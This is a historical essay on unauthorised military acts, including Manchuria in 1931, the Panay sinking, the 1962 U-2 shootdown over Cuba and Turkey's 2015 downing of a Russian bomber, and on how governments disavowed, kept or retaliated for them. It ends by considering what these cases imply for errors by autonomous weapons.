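Rumours of the plot reached Tokyo. On 15 September 1931 the consul in Mukden (now Shenyang) reported that the army was gathering troops and munitions, and the War Ministry sent a general, Tatekawa, to stop any conspiracy. An accomplice at army headquarters warned Itagaki by telegram, and the plotters brought the attack forward from 27 to 18 September, the day Tatekawa was due to arrive. Itagaki had him entertained at a restaurant, where he eventually passed out.

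At 10.20 that night a charge set by a Japanese lieutenant exploded on the railway just north of Mukden. The conspirators claimed that Chinese soldiers had fired on them, and a battalion attacked the Chinese barracks, which housed as many as 10,000 men. Zhang had ordered his troops not to resist, so the barracks fell within hours, with 24 Japanese casualties. In its proclamation, the army accused the Chinese of trying to destroy the railway and promised "drastic measures", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Memories of the Manchurian 'incident'*. By the next afternoon the Kwantung Army held Mukden and Changchun, the railway's northern terminus.

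### From non-expansion to acceptance

The cabinet met at eight o'clock on the morning after the explosion and, according to Japan's National Diet Library, immediately adopted a policy of non-expansion. War Minister Minami Jiro ordered the Kwantung Army that evening not to widen the fighting. Wakatsuki already doubted the official story and asked Minami how the world would regard Japan if its own army turned out to have plotted the incident.

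The Kwantung Army had meanwhile asked for help from the Korea Army, Japan's garrison in colonial Korea. Troops needed the emperor's sanction to leave Korea for foreign territory, but on 21 September General Hayashi Senjuro sent a brigade across the border without it. The cabinet reluctantly funded the operation, though it could have refused. *Reijiro Wakatsuki and the Manchurian Incident* (Shingetsu News Agency, 2024) explains this as a way to avoid an open political clash with the army. The emperor also sanctioned the crossing afterwards. Four days after the explosion, the government had adopted this unauthorised act while it was still trying to contain the Kwantung Army's.

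The cabinet restrained the army in northern Manchuria for a time. On 23 September it told the army to stay out of the region, and it resisted an attempt to use staged unrest as a reason for occupying Harbin. But the army took Tsitsihar, another northern city, in mid-November. Wakatsuki's government fell on 12 December, and the new prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, was more willing to accept the conquest. The army occupied Harbin in February 1932 and proclaimed a puppet state, Manchukuo, on 1 March. Inukai withheld formal recognition because he feared foreign reactions. In May young officers murdered him for trying to bring the armed forces under civilian control, and his successor's government recognised Manchukuo in September.

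### Why the cabinet did not undo it

Wakatsuki had little power to enforce an order to withdraw. Under the constitution, the armed forces answered to the emperor, not the cabinet, and the resignation of an army or navy minister could bring the government down. Much of Tokyo's information about Manchuria also came from the Kwantung Army. The day after the attack, Wakatsuki told a court secretary that he was "quite powerless to restrain the military".

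He and his colleagues also had reason to fear for their lives. A secret society of army officers, the Sakurakai, plotted coups in March and October 1931, and the October plan included killing Wakatsuki and his foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro. An ultranationalist had shot the previous prime minister in November 1930. Rumours also circulated that the Kwantung Army would break away from Japan if the government kept interfering.

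The conquest was also popular. Japan was in a severe depression, and many people, particularly in the countryside, saw Manchuria as an economic lifeline. The army and its civilian allies had encouraged this view with pamphlets and speaking tours before the attack, and most newspapers supported the campaign once it began. In the election of February 1932, Wakatsuki's party lost 127 seats and its majority. The result confirmed the government's acceptance of the conquest but did not cause it, since Inukai was already in office.

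Anderson gives more weight to the weakness of foreign resistance. The cabinet had feared a Soviet attack, economic sanctions and isolation, but Zhang's troops mostly held back, the Soviet Union offered a non-aggression pact, and the Western powers did little. Each month without serious consequences made the ministers who had urged caution look wrong. By then, the cabinet would have had to give up territory that the army had already won. There were 2,530 deaths in the whole campaign.

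The conquest still hurt Japan's economy. Time reported in December 1931 that a Chinese boycott had helped to cut Japan's monthly exports to China to $5.2 million, from $16.2 million a year earlier, and that Japan's gold reserves had halved. But the damage is hard to separate from the effects of the Depression and of Britain's departure from the gold standard that September. The damage also did little to restrain the officers responsible for the attack, and it fell on a government that had opposed them.

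### The League and the United States

China appealed to the League of Nations on 21 September. Japan's delegates assured the League's Council that Japan wanted no territory and would withdraw its troops to the railway zone as soon as Japanese lives and property were safe. This was only a partial disavowal, because the government publicly defended the army's story that it had acted in self-defence while privately trying to stop the advance. When the Council voted in October on a date for withdrawal, Japan cast the only vote against, which blocked the decision because it required unanimity.

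The US Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, reminded Japan of its treaty obligations but at first avoided stronger pressure, because Japan's ambassador had persuaded him that it would only weaken the civilians in the cabinet. On 24 September, Stimson sent identical notes to China and Japan, saying he hoped both would stop fighting. Anderson writes that Washington and London understood within days that Tokyo had lost control of the Kwantung Army, and that this probably softened their response. They read Japanese politics correctly, but their restraint deprived Wakatsuki of his best argument for withdrawal, that keeping Manchuria would be dangerous. Stronger pressure might have helped him, or it might have united the country behind the army sooner.

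Stimson announced in January 1932 that the United States would not recognise changes made in breach of its treaty rights or of the 1928 pact renouncing war. The League sent a commission of inquiry under Lord Lytton, a British politician, whose report appeared after Japan had recognised Manchukuo. The report rejected the claim of self-defence, though it allowed that officers on the spot might have believed they were defending themselves. It did not establish who had set the charge. It also described Japan's unusual position in Manchuria before the attack, including its control of police and taxation in railway towns, and the post-war Tokyo tribunal (IMTFE) later endorsed that description. Those rights had made it easier to present an invasion as the protection of a railway. The League's Assembly adopted the report's findings in February 1933 by 42 votes to one, and Japan left the League but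 kept the territory.

Ishiwara and Itagaki were never punished for their disobedience. Ishiwara received a decoration and early promotion, and Itagaki later became war minister. These rewards gave officers good reason to expect that their superiors would approve unauthorised action after the event. Inukai had warned in a letter of February 1932 that they might learn to expect this.

### The sinking of the *Panay*

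By December 1937 Japan and China were at full-scale war, and Japanese troops were about to capture Nanjing, the Chinese capital. The American gunboat USS *Panay* had taken embassy staff, journalists and other civilians up the Yangtze to safety, together with three Standard Oil tankers. On the afternoon of 12 December Japanese naval aircraft bombed and machine-gunned the vessels, sinking the *Panay*. Two American sailors, a tanker captain and an Italian journalist died, and dozens of people were wounded.

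Japan's foreign minister, Hirota Koki, went to the American embassy in Tokyo the next day to apologise. His government called the attack a mistake and promised to pay an indemnity and prevent another attack. It recalled Rear Admiral Mitsunami Teizo, who commanded the naval air units involved, saying he had not taken every precaution, and said it had disciplined other officers. Many Japanese people sent letters of condolence and donations to the embassy. In April 1938 Japan paid $2,214,007.36, the full sum Washington had claimed.

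Whether the airmen knew they were attacking an American ship remains in dispute. The weather was clear, and the *Panay* displayed large American flags, some painted on its awnings. American officials had also told the Japanese where it was. The aircraft attacked repeatedly, and Japanese soldiers in a launch later fired on the ship and briefly boarded it. Suspicion also fell on Colonel Hashimoto Kingoro, founder of the Sakurakai, whose artillery had shelled a British gunboat upriver that morning. The navy disciplined its airmen but had no authority over an army colonel.

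One point in favour of the Japanese explanation is that the army had told the navy that Chinese troops were escaping upriver by ship, and the pilots had set out to sink those ships. Okumiya Masatake, who led some of the dive-bombers, maintained after the war that the crews had not recognised the *Panay*. He had an obvious interest in that account, but Japan's naval leaders had little to gain from provoking the United States. The pilots may also have made a mistake while soldiers on the river knew whose ship it was. Tokyo's prompt regret does not settle whether the attack was deliberate, because a government can sincerely regret an attack that its men made on purpose.

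The United States settled without accepting Japan's account of the attack. In its reply on 25 December, it welcomed Japan's admission of responsibility and offer of amends, but said it would rely on the US Navy's court of inquiry for the facts. Norman Alley, a newsreel cameraman on board, filmed the attack. By his account, President Roosevelt asked him to leave out footage of aircraft flying so low that a mistake would have seemed implausible.

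Roosevelt had considered economic sanctions and explored naval cooperation with Britain, but he had little support for a confrontation. Many Americans asked why the ship had been in China at all. In January 1938 the House of Representatives came within 21 votes of taking up a constitutional amendment that would have required a referendum before most declarations of war. Japan had also met the main American demands, so the United States had little reason to refuse the settlement. Japan paid, but its assurances proved less reliable, and its bombing continued to damage American missions and businesses in China.

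Hirota's government had little to lose by repudiating the attack. The sinking had won it no territory, and no large public movement wanted to defend the pilots. Standing by the attack risked conflict with a major naval power that supplied much of Japan's oil.

### Beyond two cases

Two incidents from one country cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Anderson compares many more cases, although he considers only territorial gains. He defines inadvertent expansion as territorial expansion that people on the edge of a state or empire plan and carry out without authorisation from leaders in the capital. These people, who may be soldiers, officials, traders or explorers, act deliberately, so the expansion is "inadvertent" only from the capital's point of view.

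Anderson assembled 258 cases in which great powers expanded by force or coercion between 1816 and 2014. He could establish who took the initiative in 251 of them, of which 55 (22 per cent) were inadvertent. Britain and France account for 39 of the 55, and Manchuria was the last. He suspects the true number is higher, because leaders embarrassed by such episodes had reason to conceal them.

Communications made the largest difference. Only 8 per cent of acquisitions were inadvertent where the territory had a telegraph station when it was taken, compared with 38 per cent where it did not. Anderson still finds a gap of 23 percentage points after controlling for date, distance and several other factors. Expansion that risked conflict with another significant power was also 14 percentage points less likely to be inadvertent, though this result weakens when he controls for cases in sub-Saharan Africa.

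These figures compare unauthorised conquests with authorised ones. They do not measure how often governments gave unauthorised gains back, because Anderson counted only expansion that succeeded. Attempts that governments quickly rejected often left few records.

Anderson identifies three pressures on governments to keep such gains. The resources needed for conquest have already been spent, the public and other politicians rally to the people who carried it out, and withdrawal looks like a humiliation. All three appeared when a British general, Charles Napier, conquered Sind, now in Pakistan, without permission in 1843. Ministers in London were appalled, but one of them, William Gladstone, later recalled that the mischief of keeping Sind seemed "less than the mischief of abandoning it". Anderson weighs these pressures against the danger of economic isolation, war with a regional power or a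 serious clash with another great power. He argues that this danger usually determines what the government does, and he tests the argument on five pairs of cases.

| Capital | Gain kept | Gain refused or given up | What leaders feared in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Florida, 1818–19 | Texas, 1836–37 | War with Mexico |
| St Petersburg | Chimkent and Tashkent, 1864–66 | Ili region, 1881 | War with China |
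| Paris | Tonkin, 1882–83 | Tonkin, 1873–74 | German and British reactions |
| Tokyo and Rome | Manchuria, 1931–32 | Fiume, 1919–20 | American, British and French opposition |
| Berlin | East Africa, 1885 | Kenya and Uganda, 1890 | Conflict with Britain |

Fiume, now Rijeka in Croatia, is the closest counterpart to Manchuria. In September 1919 the Italian poet Gabriele D'Annunzio marched on the city with 186 soldiers. Troops who had orders to stop him joined him instead, and he took the city without a death. Like Wakatsuki, Prime Minister Francesco Nitti faced a popular conquest, a disloyal army and rumours of assassins. But the United States, Britain and France refused to let Italy keep the city. Italy also owed its wartime allies the equivalent of $3.5 billion and needed more American credit. Nitti's government rejected the seizure within weeks. D'Annunzio held the city until December 1920,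 when a warship shelled his palace, and Italy never punished him.

The comparison supports Anderson, but foreign pressure was not the only difference between the cases. Italian voters backed Nitti two months after the seizure, whereas Japanese voters turned against Wakatsuki's party. Manchuria also fits poorly with a theory that treats risk as an objective condition. It belonged to China, which Anderson classes as a regional power, and it bordered the Soviet Union, so by his criteria it was a risky acquisition. The change in the autumn of 1931 was in Japanese leaders' estimate of the danger. Leaders can misjudge the danger, as the French did over Tonkin in 1883, when they expected no serious Chinese intervention and were soon at war.

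Great powers now rarely take territory this way, but Anderson cites data from Dan Altman and Melissa Lee suggesting that soldiers may have acted without civilian orders in about one in five attempted conquests since 1950. In 1984, for example, Thailand's army chief seized disputed villages on the border with Laos, apparently without the prime minister's permission.

### What a machine's error could win

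Anderson's theory attributes unauthorised conquest to two conditions. The capital knows less than the people on the spot, and those people want something different. Only the first clearly applies to an autonomous weapon. A government may know little about what its weapon has detected, especially if the weapon has no control link, much as a nineteenth-century minister waited months for news by ship. But because the weapon has no ambitions, a working recall signal might be enough to stop a drone, whereas better communications could not make the Kwantung Army obey.

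The people who launch the weapon may still have ambitions of their own. Ishiwara had to arrange an explosion and a false report of Chinese gunfire. A modern officer who wanted a war could give a weapon a loose target profile and a search area close to the border, wait for it to attack, and blame the software. The government might then mistake a mutiny for a malfunction. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know who chose the settings as well as what the weapon did.

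A drone's mistake can give its owner a military advantage, even though a drone cannot occupy a province. Suppose one state's drone wrongly destroys a neighbour's air-defence radar and leaves a stretch of border unwatched for weeks. The owner could apologise and pay for the radar but still send reconnaissance flights through the gap. Keeping its aircraft away until the radar was working again would give up the advantage, and would be better evidence of good faith than an apology alone.

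Some of the pressures that defeated Wakatsuki would be weaker if an autonomous weapon had made the attack. No faction of officers would threaten a coup to protect a piece of software, and the public would have no hero like D'Annunzio to rally around. Voters might still celebrate the result, and ministers might still think an apology would look weak. But a government in control of its forces could hardly claim to be powerless, so if it kept what the attack had gained, its neighbour could reasonably treat that as a choice. The neighbour would also have less reason to hold back as Stimson did, because there might be no struggling moderates to protect.

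The *Panay* attack is a closer parallel to a targeting error than Manchuria, since the airmen had permission to attack ships and Japan claimed that they had chosen the wrong ones. Japan recalled an admiral for inadequate precautions, and a government could apply the same penalty to whoever approved an autonomous weapon for use. The American response suggests that two governments could reach a settlement after a machine's error without agreeing on what the weapon had detected. Roosevelt's government accepted the apology and the money but kept to its own version of the facts, at a time when it had strong reasons to avoid a war.

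## Cuba in 1962 and Turkey in 2015: whether to retaliate for a shot that may not have been ordered

Japan apologised to Roosevelt within a day of the *Panay* attack. President Kennedy had neither an apology nor an explanation on 27 October 1962, when he learnt that a Soviet missile had destroyed an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy did not retaliate, although he did not know that Soviet officers had fired without Moscow's approval. In November 2015 Turkish fighters shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber on the Syrian border. Turkey's prime minister said he had given the order, and Russia imposed sanctions. Turkish politicians blamed the pilots only after the two governments had begun to reconcile. Both cases are relevant to how an injured government should respond before it knows who decided to shoot. They don't show how a government would treat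 a machine's error, because people decided to fire in both.

### Soviet officers open fire

The Soviet Union had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and a U-2 photographed them on 14 October. Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded their removal. By 27 October most Soviet commanders there expected an American invasion.

On 22 October 1962 Moscow told General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba, to prepare to repel a landing alongside the Cuban army. *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (Malinovsky, 1962) excluded from this order the weapons of "Statsenko" and the "cargo" of "Beloborodov", meaning the ballistic missiles and the nuclear warheads. Four days later Pliyev told Moscow that he would use all his anti-aircraft weapons if American aircraft struck Soviet positions, and Moscow agreed. The historian Serhii Plokhy, drawing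 on Soviet officers' recollections, writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine that at about eight on the morning of 27 October Pliyev ordered his troops to fire only if the enemy attacked directly. He also told them not to shoot at an American aircraft without his personal order.

Soviet radar picked up Anderson's aircraft at 9.12. It spent more than an hour photographing Soviet positions and did not answer radio calls. Regimental commanders pressed the duty officer of their air-defence division for permission to fire, and he telephoned headquarters near Havana. Pliyev, who had kidney disease and had not slept, had gone to rest. Two of his deputies, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, were at the command post and knew of the prohibition. Grechko feared that Washington would have the photographs within hours, and a radar operator warned that the aircraft would be gone in five minutes. Grechko decided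 to shoot it down and told Garbuz, "I guess we'll both answer for it." The U-2 then vanished from radar for a few minutes, but the order stood, and a missile crew near Banes destroyed the aircraft when it reappeared.

The next day, the *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962) gave the same motive, to keep the photographs out of American hands. It did not mention that the officers had lacked authority to fire. Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) suggests a more specific worry, that the pilot might have found the nuclear cruise missiles near the American base at Guantanamo. It also attributes the shot to Cuban and Soviet troops together, but the memorandum names a Soviet regiment.

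Plokhy concludes that the officers broke explicit orders from Moscow, but the telegrams are less clear. On 28 October Malinovsky criticised Pliyev's timing, telling him he had been "too hasty" because a peaceful agreement was emerging. The evidence that the generals knowingly exceeded their authority comes mainly from the officers' own accounts, given decades later. Garbuz's account is credible because he had little to gain from the admission, but the prohibition he described came from Pliyev, not Moscow.

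### What Kennedy's advisers thought had happened

Kennedy was meeting his advisers, a group known as the ExComm, when the news arrived. At four o'clock the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told them only that one aircraft was overdue and that several others had been fired on from the ground, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). Confirmation came partly from an intercepted Cuban military message, cited in the CIA's *The Crisis USSR/Cuba*, that placed the wreckage and the pilot's body in the east of the island.

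The ExComm therefore identified the weapon fairly quickly. Zelikow and May note in their edition of the White House recordings that an intelligence briefing on 23 October had covered the Soviets' exclusive role in manning missile sites. The ExComm assumed that a Soviet crew had fired, though nobody could prove it that evening. The advisers could only infer who had told the crew to fire.

Kennedy and his advisers mostly inferred that Moscow had decided to fire. On 26 October Khrushchev had sent a private letter that seemed to offer to withdraw the missiles from Cuba in return for a promise not to invade. The next morning he had publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy asked how to reconcile the first letter with what looked like a change of orders. McNamara did not know. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior diplomat, reasoned that an undisciplined Cuban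 gun crew might open fire by accident but a Russian missile crew would not. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, thought that either Khrushchev's colleagues had overruled him or the Soviet leaders believed they could get better terms. Vice President Lyndon Johnson did worry about some "crazy Russian captain" pulling a trigger, but he was talking about plans to drop flares at night.

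Part of the pattern the advisers saw was a coincidence. Cuban gunners had also fired on low-flying American aircraft that day, but they were obeying orders. According to a chronology reposted on rvsn.ruzhany.info, Fidel Castro had told them to engage every American aircraft over the island. It was natural for the advisers to read the Cuban fire, the unauthorised Soviet shot and a harder letter from Khrushchev as one policy.

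### Why Kennedy did not strike the missile site

Kennedy had agreed several days before the shootdown that American forces would retaliate immediately if a surface-to-air missile brought down a U-2, and General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded him of it, according to History News Network. At first the ExComm talked as though the attack would go ahead at dawn. McNamara wanted to announce the loss, partly because that would give them an excuse to hit the site. Kennedy first wanted to hear whether the Cuban government said it had shot the aircraft down.

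He also doubted that a single raid would achieve much. Destroying one site would leave the next U-2 exposed to all the others, and fighters could not protect low-flying aircraft from guns on the ground. Kennedy preferred to wait a day and, if the firing continued, to attack all the anti-aircraft missile sites together.

Some of the most aggressive officers in Washington also opposed the small reprisal, though they had just recommended a full air attack on Cuba by 29 October, followed by an invasion. In the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force objects that it would invite retaliation, with "little to gain and a lot to lose". The Army's chief of staff feared that Khrushchev might launch one of his missiles. Taylor replied that if retaliation had been wise on 23 October, it was still wise on the 27th, but according to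 a note in the document, he had misremembered the Chiefs' earlier position.

By the end of the evening Kennedy had made any attack conditional on the next day's events. Bundy wrote in *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* that the decision would await the next day's reconnaissance flights and replies from Khrushchev and from U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) records Kennedy as saying that American aircraft should destroy the sites if the Soviets or Cubans fired again and he knew the result of U Thant's talks. Meanwhile, he kept up the pressure by calling up 24 air reserve squadrons, with 14,000 personnel. Planners also arranged for a transport aircraft with a fighter escort to take photographs from outside the missiles' range, which reduced the chance of a second loss.

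That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, warned the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the president was under strong pressure to return fire if the shooting continued, and that returning fire would start a chain reaction (*Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*). He also privately assured Dobrynin that the American missiles in Turkey would be removed.

Plokhy argues that the loss of the aircraft drove Kennedy to intensify his search for a settlement. The recordings suggest a smaller effect. The ExComm spent only a few minutes at a time on the U-2, and Kennedy had been leaning towards a trade over the Turkish missiles before he heard about it. The recordings also show that he and most of his advisers thought the shot was probably deliberate. He still held off attacking the site that fired it, because a reprisal would have done little to protect his pilots and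 might have wrecked a settlement he badly wanted.

### How Moscow tightened control

Khrushchev learnt on the morning of 28 October that officers in Cuba had fired, and his aide Oleg Troianovsky recalled that he was seriously alarmed. Khrushchev told the Communist Party's ruling Presidium that he intended to remove the missiles, and it agreed. Plokhy considers the loss of control a key factor in that decision, though Khrushchev also had Kennedy's offer and good reason to expect an attack.

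Malinovsky's telegram criticising Pliyev's haste, sent at four that afternoon, also ordered him to begin dismantling the R-12 ballistic missiles. At 6.30 p.m. Malinovsky told him to keep fighter aircraft on the ground to avoid collisions with American reconnaissance planes, and referred to an existing order not to use S-75s, the type of missile that had killed Anderson. Within about a day, the officers had lost the means to repeat their act, but they do not seem to have suffered much else. A government that wanted to persuade foreigners of its innocence would usually punish someone publicly, as Japan did when it recalled Admiral Mitsunami.

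Malinovsky probably sent his telegram categorically forbidding Pliyev to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's orders before the shootdown, though it looks like a reaction to it. The telegram is timed at 4.30 p.m. on 27 October, and the missiles hit Anderson's aircraft at 6.20 p.m., if both documents use Moscow time. Moscow already feared losing control of its most dangerous weapons but paid less attention to the conventional missiles that its officers used.

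### The other U-2

Kennedy's own side committed an unauthorised act that day. Captain Charles Maultsby got lost while flying a U-2 back from the North Pole and strayed over Chukotka, in the far east of the Soviet Union. At 1.41 p.m. McNamara heard that an aircraft was missing off Alaska, and 22 minutes later an officer told the Joint Chiefs that Anderson was overdue. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska.

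In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, Khrushchev (1962) accepted Kennedy's terms but also protested about the flight. He asked whether it was a provocation and said his forces could easily have mistaken the aircraft for a nuclear bomber. He also recalled an earlier intrusion near Sakhalin, which the United States had blamed on bad weather. He accepted that the weather had been poor, but argued that it could not have carried an American aircraft into Soviet airspace if nobody had ordered flights nearby. The same argument would apply to an autonomous weapon, because its owner chose to send it where an error would be dangerous, even if the owner did not choose the error itself.

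Kennedy replied that afternoon in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (Kennedy, 1962). He said that the aircraft had been unarmed, had carried no cameras and had been sampling the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests when the pilot made "a serious navigational error". He expressed regret and promised precautions against another. Khrushchev could not check most of this, and he had received a similar promise after Sakhalin. But the aircraft had gone home without doing any damage, and the explanation fitted its behaviour.

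Neither man mentioned Anderson in these letters. Khrushchev came closest when he warned that American flights over Cuba could have dangerous consequences. He did not disavow the shot, and Kennedy did not ask him to. If Khrushchev had disavowed it, he would have had to admit that Soviet generals on an island full of nuclear weapons had fired without permission. If he had defended it, Kennedy would have found it harder to leave the shot unanswered. Silence suited both men, and it was possible because each already had what he most needed and Kennedy could treat the withdrawal of the missiles as a better guarantee than any explanation.

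### Seventeen seconds over Hatay

Turkey's leaders did the opposite in 2015 and claimed the shot immediately. In 2012, after Syria shot down a Turkish reconnaissance jet, Turkey had tightened its rules of engagement and announced that it would treat any military force approaching from Syria as a threat. Turkey protested when Russian aircraft entered its airspace in early October 2015, soon after Russia began bombing in Syria.

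On the morning of 24 November two Russian Su-24 bombers flew close to Hatay, a Turkish province that juts into Syria. Turkey told the UN Security Council that its forces had warned two aircraft of unknown nationality ten times in five minutes, and that both had then flown up to 1.36 miles across the border and stayed for 17 seconds. One left, and Turkish F-16s fired on the other, which crashed in Syria. Fighters on the ground shot and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Oleg Peshkov, as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died during the rescue of the navigator.

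Russia published a map on which the bomber never left Syria. President Vladimir Putin said the missile had hit it about a kilometre south of the border, and the navigator denied hearing any warning. Turkey said the bomber had crossed 1.15 miles of its territory in 17 seconds, which would mean it was flying at about 390 kilometres an hour, very slow for a jet bomber. A US military spokesman confirmed that American forces had heard the Turkish warnings. An American official told Reuters anonymously that the bomber had briefly entered Turkey, as Turkey claimed, but that the missile had struck it over Syria, as Russia claimed.

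Prime Minister Ahmet Davutoğlu told his party's members of parliament the next day that the armed forces had carried out orders he had given personally. He probably meant that he had approved the rules in advance and the air force had applied them, since he could hardly have decided on this particular aircraft in 17 seconds. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan refused to apologise, though he said Turkey might have acted differently if it had known the aircraft was Russian. Even at this stage, Turkey's leaders accepted the decision to fire while suggesting that they had not meant to fire on Russia.

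An advance order like this resembles the instructions in an autonomous weapon more closely than anything that happened in Cuba. Much like a target profile, Davutoğlu's rules described a type of target, an unidentified military aircraft that crossed from Syria and ignored warnings. A government that approves such a rule has ordered every shot that correctly applies it, including any it later regrets.

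### Russia's retaliation and Erdoğan's letter

Putin called the attack a stab in the back. Within days Russia had stationed S-400 long-range air-defence missiles at its Syrian base, moved the cruiser *Moskva* closer to the coast, given its bombers fighter escorts and cut military contacts with Turkey. Turkish aircraft stopped flying missions over Syria for months. Russia gained much freer use of the sky over northern Syria without firing at a Turkish aircraft.

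On 28 November Putin signed a decree imposing sanctions. Russia banned charter flights to Turkey and told travel companies to stop selling holidays there. From 1 January 2016 it barred many Turkish fruits, vegetables and other foods, restricted the hiring of Turkish workers and ended visa-free travel. In the decree, Russia justified the measures as protection of national security, not as countermeasures in the legal sense. Russian visitors to Turkey fell from about 3.6 million in 2015 to under 900,000 in 2016, and Turkish exports to Russia fell from about $3.6 billion to $1.7 billion. Sanctions were only one cause. Exports had already fallen sharply in 2015 as Russia's economy shrank, and terrorist attacks kept tourists of many nationalities away.

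Russia also limited its retaliation. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said it would not go to war with Turkey, a NATO member. It kept selling Turkey natural gas, which met over half of Turkish demand and earned Russia a great deal of money. The sanctions were large enough to hurt Turkey, and Russia could lift them one at a time.

Russian officials wanted an apology, compensation and punishment for those responsible. They waited seven months for the apology. In May 2016 Davutoğlu, who had said he gave the order, left office after falling out with Erdoğan, and his successor wanted to repair Turkey's foreign relations. On 27 June the Kremlin announced a letter in which Erdoğan wrote that Turkey had never wished or intended to shoot down a Russian aircraft. Russian officials said he had apologised. Turkish officials preferred to say that he had expressed regret and asked the pilot's family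 to excuse Turkey. The new prime minister, Binali Yıldırım, said that Turkey was ready to pay compensation, but withdrew the offer the next day.

Putin accepted it. The two presidents spoke by telephone on 29 June, and Putin lifted the restrictions on tourism the next day. Russia lifted the food bans more slowly, some in October 2016 and most of the others during 2017, with tomatoes among the last. As in the *Panay* settlement, the governments never agreed on the facts. Russia did not admit that its aircraft had entered Turkish airspace, and Turkey did not accept the Russian flight track.

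### Two injured governments compared

| | United States, October 1962 | Russia, November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| What it knew | A surface-to-air missile, probably with a Soviet crew, had killed the pilot; it did not know who had ordered the shot | Turkish fighters had fired, and Turkey's prime minister claimed the order |
| What the other side told it | Nothing about the order | That the attack was justified |
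| How long it waited | Postponed a reprisal overnight; the crisis eased the next morning | Military steps within two days, sanctions within four |
| What it wanted | Soviet missiles out of Cuba without a war | An apology, payment and punishment, and safety for its aircraft over Syria |
| What it did | No reprisal for the aircraft | Sanctions and new air defences, but no armed attack |

The risk of war is a better explanation than uncertainty about orders for why Kennedy held back and Putin retaliated. The reprisal Kennedy was considering would have killed Soviet soldiers when Soviet missiles in Cuba appeared ready to fire. Putin could ban imports of Turkish tomatoes with little risk of war, and he too avoided force against a member of a nuclear-armed alliance. Uncertainty fits the timing of the two leaders' decisions, but it doesn't fit the recordings from 1962, in which Kennedy's advisers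 leaned towards the view that Moscow had ordered the shot.

Claiming responsibility also made it harder for the other side to hold back. Once Davutoğlu had claimed the order and Erdoğan had refused to apologise, Putin could not have let the matter drop without seeming to accept that Turkey might do it again. Khrushchev's silence was poor evidence of innocence, but it left Kennedy more room for restraint than a public claim of responsibility would have done.

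### Blaming the pilots afterwards

On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish armed forces attempted a coup. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States. Gülen denied any role. Within days Turkish officials disclosed that the two pilots involved in shooting down the Su-24 were in custody on suspicion of taking part in the coup. Melih Gökçek, the mayor of Ankara, claimed that Gülen's network had used the shootdown to ruin relations with Russia. Erdoğan was more cautious and spoke of an investigation into the pilots' links.

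This is weak evidence about November 2015. The claim contradicted what the prime minister had said at the time, when he could have asked his air force what had happened. It surfaced just as the government had a strong reason to blame Gülen for as much as possible. The arrests concerned the coup, so they did not establish that anyone had disobeyed an order eight months earlier. Even a pilot secretly loyal to Gülen may have fired exactly when the rules required it. On the other hand, air force officers did take part in the coup, and some of them may well have wanted to embarrass Erdoğan. To make the case, Turkey needed to show that the pilots had departed from their instructions, and it published nothing that did.

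Documents from 1962 make the Soviet account, that generals acted without Moscow's approval, more believable than Turkey's claim, even though it took much longer to become public. Malinovsky criticised Pliyev in secret the day after the shootdown, when he had no foreign audience to convince. The credibility of a disavowal depends less on how soon it becomes public than on whether records from the time support it and whether the government had already claimed the act as its own.

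A late disavowal can still be useful to both governments. Russia had begun to ease its sanctions two weeks before the coup, so the story about the pilots did not bring about the settlement, but it made the settlement easier to defend. Erdoğan could blame someone who was already his enemy, and Putin could meet him in St Petersburg on 9 August without appearing to forgive the Turkish state for an attack on Russian airmen. The story did not change Turkey's legal responsibility, because a state answers for pilots who exceed their orders. Russia could accept the story without believing it, as long as it preferred tourism, pipelines and cooperation in Syria to a longer quarrel.

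Other governments should be careful about treating such a settlement as proof that the shot was not ordered. If a state can defend a shot while it seems popular and then disown it when the consequences arrive, its next denial will be less credible, even if it is honest.

### Less time, no officer, perhaps a log

Grechko had more than an hour to wait for Pliyev or send someone to wake him. An autonomous air-defence system might have fired within seconds of detecting the aircraft. Anderson might still have survived, because Soviet orders allowed fire only against an attack, and a machine that applied them correctly would have let a photographic flight pass. Impatience and worry about photographs reaching Washington would not have affected it. The danger would have come from a machine that misclassified the flight as an attack, or from a rule like Turkey's that allowed fire after a brief intrusion.

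People can also correct a rule that is too permissive. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, by Leys, begins with an incident from the day Anderson died. American warships dropped practice depth charges to force up the Soviet submarine B-59, whose crew had been out of contact for two days and did not know whether war had started. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes and, by Leys's account, had authority to use them without asking Moscow. Its second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused consent because he did not believe the Americans were attacking. Human judgement had led to the unauthorised shot that killed Anderson, but here it prevented an authorised one. Leys argues that autonomous weapons could reduce unintended escalation if governments give them the right rules, but considers it impossible to know in advance how they would behave in a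 game of Chicken.

Automating the reply would be riskier still. American officials had agreed to attack immediately if a U-2 was lost, but Kennedy could decide against the attack because they had to ask him first. If he had delegated the reprisal to a system that attacked any site that fired, it would have killed Soviet soldiers before the ExComm heard that the aircraft was late.

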